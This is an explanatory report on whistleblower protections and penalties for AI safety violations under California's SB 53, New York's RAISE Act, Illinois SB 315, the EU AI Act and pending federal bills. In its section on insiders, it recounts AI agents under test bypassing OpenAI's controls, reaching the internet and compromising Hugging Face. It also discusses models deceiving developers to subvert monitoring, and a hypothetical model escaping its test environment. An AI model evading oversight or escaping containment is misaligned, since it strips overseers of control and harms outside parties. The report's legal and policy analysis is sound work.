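# Whistleblower protection and penalties for AI safety violations: fines, compute, procurement, finance and market access

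## What counts as an AI safety violation, and why enforcement depends on insiders

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing. A regulator or court can then penalize the company by fining it, halting an activity, or barring it from contracts or markets. Aviation, securities and health care have had both protections and penalties for decades, but they are new for the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and most comparable American laws are newer.

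The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties fall on large frontier developers.

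An AI safety violation is a breach of a legal duty about AI safety. A company that files a required incident report a day late commits a violation even if nobody was in danger. A frightening experiment is a violation only if it breaches such a duty.

Each step in enforcement depends on the one before it. A legislature imposes a duty, a company breaches it, someone sees the breach and reports it, an authority investigates, and a court or agency imposes a sanction. Suppose a developer has published a rule requiring a certain test before any new model goes into wide internal use, and a manager skips the test to save a week. An engineer notices and writes to the state's Attorney General, who investigates and sues. However large the fine, there is no suit if the engineer is too frightened to write, and the suit fails if no law made the published rule binding.

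### The duties that exist

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models used only internally. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new release, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

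The definitions do a lot of narrowing. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control. A "critical safety incident", which the company must report, is one of four events:

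- tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause reaches an event in which nobody has yet come to harm.

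All frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the act without facing that penalty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws differ in when the deadline for reporting an incident starts, which matters for enforcement. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers the incident. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* gives a developer 72 hours from when it either determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one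 did, so a company gains no time by putting off its own conclusion.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first of the state laws to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. The act also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

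| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Who receives reports, who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports go to any suitable authority); Attorney General sues |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services (24-hour reports go to any suitable authority); Attorney General sues |
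| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties in force since 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad AI law with a small part on frontier models. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in 2026 over the objections of a technology trade group. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the frontier-model part as narrower than the other states' laws, with a focus on internal channels for reporting risk and on protecting whistleblowers.

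Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to the businesses that build on their models. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. It treats Illinois separately because the law there requires someone else to check the developers' work.

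### What federal law leaves out

There is no equivalent federal statute. A September 2026 CNA explainer found no broad federal requirement that AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, and prosecutors might stretch fraud or computer-crime statutes to cover a developer that recklessly let its system commit a crime. But a test in which a model tries to disable its own monitoring may fall outside all of these laws, because it may involve no affected investor, leaked record, misled consumer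 or crime.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not close the gap because it is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the President, but no agency could fine it for that alone.

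Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute over whether it should. It also had not preempted state AI laws, meaning overridden them with a federal law. The executive branch has tried to override them. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement claiming that federal law already displaces some state rules. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

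The federal bills are still changing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the state acts. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. The year-end defence bill was still pending, though the AI provisions the roundup describes in it concern chip exports. Bills that have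 not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so any federal floor or ceiling will have to wait until at least 2027, unless the defence bill unexpectedly includes one.

### Breach of statute, breach of framework, and danger without a rule

How an authority can act on an employee's report depends on the kind of concern it raises. The clearest is a breach of statute, such as when a company fails to report an incident, omits the required risk summary from a transparency report, or makes a public safety claim it knows is false. A document, or the absence of one, is usually the proof of the breach.

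A breach of the company's own framework is harder to classify as a violation, because the company wrote the rule. The major developers published such frameworks before any law required them, and breaking one then mainly risked the company's reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has made a large frontier developer liable to a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, even if no harm follows. New York's act will do the same from 1 January 2027.

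The conversion applies only to large frontier developers and only to commitments in the framework. A pledge in a blog post or in the White House accord does not become binding in this way, though lying about it might still count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or as deception under consumer law. The company can also rewrite the framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An employee who suspects a breach therefore has to compare what happened with the version in force on that day.

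Companies may respond by writing frameworks too vague to break. The list of ten mandatory topics helps a little, since omitting one is itself a violation. New York's wording may help more. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' framework requirements as identical. The difference gives New York's Attorney General at least an argument against a vague framework. No court has tested that argument, since the New York act is not yet in effect.

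Some dangerous conduct is not covered by any rule. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the reaction in Congress was unusually broad. But the accusation, as reported, was of general recklessness, which does not violate any section of SB 53, so an attorney general would have nothing to sue over. California protects some employees who report a sufficiently grave danger even if no law has been broken, but that protection does not create a penalty for the company responsible for the danger.

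### Why outsiders rarely see a breach

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information, and recommended whistleblower protection partly because such protection can reveal more than developers choose to publish.

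SB 53 followed that advice but left much of the opacity in place. Companies must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is. Developers send summaries of internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, on a schedule they may set themselves if it is reasonable. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The act does not give the Office power to inspect a model or demand test results. If a company decides that an event was not a critical safety incident and files no report, the people who know about that decision are its own staff.

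The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, shows why enforcement depends on insiders. AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It is arguable whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident to California. Because there were no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, only the deception clause could apply. Whether it does depends on what the agents did to evade OpenAI's monitoring, what the test was designed to provoke, and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe. Hugging Face could not have determined any of this from its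 own server logs. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still writing to OpenAI for details.

In the same case, however, the victim raised the alarm, so enforcement does not depend entirely on insiders. Outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents, and California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. From 2028 the Illinois auditors will provide another check, but only once a year, whereas an employee may know about a violation the same day. Outsiders tend to notice a model's effects on the world, while evidence of a skipped test, a suppressed result or a departure from the framework is inside the company. How often employees report such things is unknown, and California's Attorney General does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries of their reports until 1 January 2027.

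## Which reports the law protects, and who may make them

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats closing that gap as a main test of any new law.

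Suppose an engineer runs the servers where a large frontier developer tests its unreleased models. She concludes from the logs of earlier tests that the next model can probably break out of its test environment. Her manager disagrees, and the test is going ahead. No harm has occurred, and she knows of no law the company has broken. Whether she can safely report her belief depends on whom the law covers, what it lets them report, how sure they must be, and whom they may tell.

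### The general position in the United States

Most private employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a statute, a contract or a court-made rule forbids it. Whistleblower statutes forbid dismissal for making certain reports. If none of them covers a report, the employer may fire the worker for making it, however serious its subject, unless another exception applies.

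Congress has protected whistleblowers piecemeal, and no single federal statute covers all private-sector workers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the private-sector statutes mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety tend to fall outside them.

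State law fills some of the gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. The engineer cannot name a violation, so section 1102.5 alone would not protect her.

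Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a worker who reports an activity that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, serious harm to even one person can be enough. Since 2022 the law has also covered former employees and individual contractors. It is not specific to AI, but until 2026 it gave an engineer in a New York office more protection than her colleague had in California, where the leading American developers are based.

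California's courts also let an employee sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this older claim gives AI staff significant rights. But the courts look for public policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, so the engineer would still have to tie her warning to one of them.

### Two groups of employees under SB 53

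California's *SB 53* added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, in force since 1 January 2026. The central rule, in section 1107.1(a), forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the developer has violated the act's transparency chapter, which contains the duties on frameworks, incident reports and public statements.

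A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Commentators disagree about how far the law protects other employees. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, writes that it excludes employees whose work does not directly address such incidents. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that all employees now have protection when they report a violation of SB 53, but that only covered employees may report a catastrophic risk as such.

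The statute supports Ganz and Koch's reading. Section 1107.1(j) preserves section 1102.5, expressly including the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Because SB 53 is a state law, section 1102.5 protects a recruiter or an accountant who reports a violation of it. Luskin is right that SB 53 does not protect employees outside the covered group who report a danger that breaks no law.

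So it matters a lot whether the engineer is a covered employee. LawAI describes a narrow reading under which only a company's safety team qualifies, or even just the part of it that works on catastrophic risk. A broad reading could cover much of the company. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes loss of property, whereas the definition that governs companies' incident reports requires death or injury. The broad reading would therefore cover almost everyone who works on information security, since they help to prevent theft.

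No court has yet chosen between these readings, but two other parts of the act favour the engineer. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, and it requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or through a yearly written notice that the employee acknowledges. If she has signed such an acknowledgement, her employer will struggle to argue that she was never covered. Her work also helps her case, because keeping a model inside its test environment is clearly a way of managing the risk that someone loses control of it. A colleague who designs the chat window would have a much weaker claim.

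An employee outside the covered group may still be able to report the danger as a violation. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, which must describe how the company manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Suppose the framework promises an independent check of the test environment before each new model goes in, and the manager has skipped the check. The engineer can then report a breach of SB 53, regardless of her job duties. This option is unavailable if the framework is vague, or if the developer is too small to have to write one.

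She must also work for a frontier developer, and outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two companies, xAI and OpenAI, that were publicly known to have crossed the act's computing threshold. Once a company has crossed it, sections 1107 and 1107.1 apply to risks from any of its foundation models (broadly capable models that can serve many tasks), including those trained with less computing power than the threshold.

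### Contractors and outside evaluators

Earlier versions of SB 53 also protected contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from two days before the legislative session was due to end, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three others said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

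The removal matters because frontier companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the engineer were a red-teamer on a three-month contract, she might know as much about the model as any employee and have no protection under SB 53. LawAI thinks that some contractors could persuade a court to treat them as employees, as do Ganz and Koch. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise, though it exempts some professional services. A person who works full time for one developer has a fair chance of success, but a specialist who tests models for several developers has a much smaller one.

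Organisations that evaluate models for developers have even less protection. Ganz and Koch argue that these evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they do not share the developers' conflicts of interest, but legislators cut their protection from SB 53 late in the process. If a developer ignores an evaluator's warning, the law does not protect an evaluator who then takes it to the developer's board or a regulator, and a confidentiality agreement can forbid both. An employee can at least take the same finding to the Attorney General.

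### The threshold of fifty people or a billion dollars

Even if the engineer is a covered employee, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. She expects a model to evade the control of its developer or user, which is one of the three kinds of incident listed in the definition of that term. The difficulty is the scale of harm the definition also requires.

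For example, if an OpenAI employee had precisely predicted the Hugging Face attack, including the absence of casualties, the prediction would have described a serious event well below the threshold. To gain protection, the employee would have had to reasonably believe that the escape might do much more harm than it did. A model that can break into one company's infrastructure might plausibly cause a billion dollars in damage elsewhere, but an engineer whose expertise is in test servers may have no basis for estimating that risk.

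LawAI's main objection is that nobody can calculate with confidence the harm from a risk that has never materialised, so an employee who fears falling short of the threshold may keep quiet. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude a risk of exactly 49 deaths. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented, and Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

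The definition excludes some dangers, however large. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths over a year might not count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so this clause would not protect an employee who reported that a model would help criminals carry out a vast attack under their own direction. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin compares this with the Nevada atomic tests, which were lawful but damaged people's health.

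The law requires less of whistleblowers than some of the criticism suggests. Its list of critical safety incidents only helps define which employees are covered and does not limit what they may report. Luskin treats the list as though harm of that kind must happen before anyone may report it, and she omits the deception clause, the only item on the list that requires no harm. Whistleblowers also need only reasonable cause to believe that the catastrophic risk is real, though Luskin suggests they must show that it is. LawAI describes the reasonable-cause standard as friendly to whistleblowers.

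The threshold also has arguments in its favor. SB 53 took away no existing protection, so the threshold limits only a new right to report dangers that break no law. The whole act concerns catastrophic risk, and the Assembly committee said it takes a "very light-touch approach", so it would be odd for its whistleblower sections to cover every hazard of every product. A report about a lawful activity may also expose trade secrets on one employee's judgment, which is some reason to reserve such reports for grave matters. LawAI similarly argues for limiting the right to covered employees, because they are probably the best able to assess such risks and will therefore make better-informed reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, although it adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers.

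These arguments justify a high threshold for regulating companies better than they justify one for protecting the people who report to regulators. If the engineer is reasonable but mistaken, the Attorney General reads her report and takes no action over the danger she described. If she is right but stays silent because she could foresee only twenty deaths, the state never receives her warning. New York has applied the lower standard to employers in every industry since 2022, so developers in California would struggle to argue that it is unworkable.

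### The federal bills

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 as S. 1792, would remove most of these limits but has not become law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would also apply to nearly every employer in American commerce, so it could protect a hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system. Its definition of artificial intelligence is broad but excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

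The bill would protect reports about two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The definition covers poorly guarded model weights. It probably does not cover the engineer's case, because no one acquires a model merely because it breaks out, unless it leaves a copy where an outsider could take it.

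The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of the definition is the bill's most important provision because it applies even if no law was broken and sets no minimum number of victims.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose such a danger. The bill's wording is slightly narrower, because it protects only reports that the company failed to respond to the danger. The engineer should meet that condition, since her manager has heard the warning and is running the test anyway. A colleague who discovered the flaw and wrote to a senator before telling anyone at the company would be less clearly protected, because the company could argue that it had no chance to respond.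 The drafters could remove this doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Courts have already interpreted the words "substantial and specific". In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a dismissed chief of the United States Park Police, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Harm that could follow only under speculative or improbable conditions did not qualify. That decision concerned a federal employee, but judges would probably consult it when interpreting the new act. The engineer's report would be much stronger if it cited a log showing that an earlier model had partly escaped than if it described a general fear that capable models escape.

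The bill would give outside evaluators partial protection. An evaluation firm could not dismiss a staff member for reporting a developer to a regulator. But because the bill protects individuals, it would probably not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. However, senators file hundreds of amendments to the bill, and many never receive a vote. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. Lau and colleagues reported that the defence bill was still pending on 1 December, so the amendment had not become law by then.

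The separate bill has not become law either. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Representative Jay Obernolte co-sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460. Both bills lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Three of the six original Senate sponsors were Democrats,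 though, so the new majority may well take up the idea again.

The House draft of the Great American AI Act also had whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues count it among the proposals that use a reasonable-belief standard and protect both internal and external reports, but they rank Grassley's bill above it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills, and that its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but Trahan's rewrite has put that plan in doubt. The draft's whistleblower protections will become law only if a successor bill includes them and passes.

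Federal preemption could narrow the range of reports that California law protects. If Congress displaced SB 53's transparency duties, as Trahan's office said the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, companies could no longer violate them, and ordinary employees would lose that ground for a protected report. They could still use section 1102.5 to report breaches of any federal duties that replaced SB 53's.

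### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut's SB 5 will probably protect few whistleblowers, because a state employment law mainly helps people who work in that state. An engineer in California would have to rely on California law.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the act. This protection took effect on 2 August 2026 through each member state's own legislation. The directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects those who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not cover family members, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

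The directive protects reports of breaches, including potential breaches that are very likely to occur, but has no separate category for dangers. That omission matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is wider than SB 53's duty to describe precautions and follow them. An engineer in Paris who reasonably believes that her employer is ignoring an AI model's likely escape can report a breach of the duty to mitigate.

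An employer might argue that a report about an unreleased model isn't protected, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But for models with systemic risk, the European Commission's guidelines interpret the duty to assess and mitigate risks as applying throughout the model's life, starting with training. Until a court decides the question, protection is less certain for reports about unreleased models than for reports about models already on the market.

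### How sure the person must be, and whom they may tell

None of these laws requires the whistleblower to be right. They differ more in the recipients they allow.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the person must believe | Whom the person may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law | A government or law enforcement agency; a supervisor; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
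| SB 53, section 1107.1 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Reasonable cause to believe in a danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a supervisor; a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| New York Labor Law 740 | In force | Reasonable belief in a violation, or in a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor; a public body, usually after an effort to tell the employer |
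| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Reasonable belief in an AI violation or security vulnerability | A regulator or law enforcement agency; the Attorney General; any member or committee of Congress; a supervisor; a colleague with authority to act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | In effect for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true | The employer; the competent authority; the public in limited cases |

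Under SB 53, large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe "in good faith" to be a danger or a violation. Protection from retaliation requires the stronger "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard can use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company punishes her. An employee is therefore safer if she checks, before using the channel, that her evidence would support the stronger standard.

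SB 53 is also unclear about who may receive reports. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Another section shows that it means California's, since it requires the Attorney General to summarise covered employees' reports for the state's Legislature and Governor. Luskin also asks whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", which the text doesn't make clear. Grassley's bill would settle this by naming Congress. SB 53's list of recipients omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, but an employee who reports a violation there can rely on section 1102.5.

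SB 53 would not expressly protect the engineer if she took her logs to a newspaper, even if she thought the danger was imminent. Grassley's bill does not list the press or the public among the recipients of protected reports. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

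## What a dismissed employee must prove, and can win

Suppose the engineer sends her logs to California's Attorney General, and six weeks later the company abolishes her job in what it calls a reorganisation. Even if SB 53 protects her report, the company may still dismiss her for an unrelated reason. To win, she has to connect the dismissal to the report and file before the deadline.

### Filing the claim

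Under SB 53, the engineer can sue or complain to California's Labor Commissioner. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, employees have one year from the retaliatory act to complain to the Commissioner, unless a particular law says otherwise. Section 1107.1 sets no deadline for a lawsuit, so California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute would probably apply.

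Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a dismissed employee ask a judge for a temporary order while her case is pending, so she has good reason to act quickly. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. The section doesn't list what a judge may order, but the obvious request is to keep her in her job until the case ends. An appeal would not suspend the order, though the company could still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

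Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, a dismissed employee would first complain to the U.S. Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from a federal aviation law, which gives an employee 90 days to complain, compared with 180 under Sarbanes-Oxley, the securities law. If investigators find reasonable cause, the department can order the employer to reinstate her before any hearing. If the department issues no final decision within 180 days, and she hasn't delayed the case in bad faith, she can take it to a federal court and ask for a jury.

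Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee can bring that lawsuit only if she has already complained to the department. She must sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when she knew or should have known the important facts, whichever ends sooner. But an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer would probably miss the 90-day deadline for complaining to the department, and so lose her right to sue.

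### Connecting the dismissal to the report

SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley and the federal bill divide the burden of proof in the same way. The employee must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a much higher standard, which requires a high probability.

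California applies the same test to its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5. Some courts had used an older test from federal discrimination law, which required the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the California Supreme Court rejected the older test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022, which made these claims harder for employers to defend against.

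The leading federal case on the contributing-factor test concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, although he had recently received a strong performance review. The bank blamed a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). A jury sided with Murray in 2017 (Bloomberg Tax, *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal*, 2022).

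UBS argued on appeal that Murray also had to prove "retaliatory intent", which the courts treated as something like hostility towards him for reporting. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed with the bank. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

The Court began with the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley, which forbids an employer to "discriminate" against an employee because of a protected report. To discriminate normally means to treat someone differently, which a manager can do without hostility. The engineer's manager might like her and still dismiss her because he fears her next report will delay a launch.

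The Court also relied on the two-step burden of proof. Employees rarely have direct evidence of what a manager was thinking, so once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must explain its decision. Requiring her to prove hostility first would defeat the purpose of that rule. UBS objected that innocent employers would then be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that the second step protects them, because an employer wins if it proves that it would have treated the employee the same way had she made no report.

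A year after Murray's victory, a divided Second Circuit panel threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) because of how the trial judge had defined a contributing factor. She had told jurors that it was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority held that a report must actually cause the dismissal or help to cause it. It feared that jurors might have asked whether whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, instead of whether it got Murray dismissed. They might also have counted irrelevant effects. For example, if a company consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected the process even if it played no part in the decision.

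In his Supreme Court petition (2025), Murray counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, so the disagreement remains. It matters for AI because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act relies on the aviation provision that the Second Circuit was interpreting. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, an engineer in New York would probably face a stricter test than one in California, where the federal appeals court has used the broader definition. California's state courts, which will interpret SB 53, do not have to follow either definition.

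Congress could avoid much of this argument by copying a rule that already covers federal employees. They can prove that a report contributed to the action against them by showing that the official who took it knew about the report and acted within a reasonable time. Six weeks would probably be soon enough for the engineer. California's SB 497 (California Legislature, 2023) presumes retaliation for some Labor Code claims if the employer acts within 90 days, but Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption.

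### When the company gives another reason

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protections, write that the dismissal came within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. They rely on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating against him.

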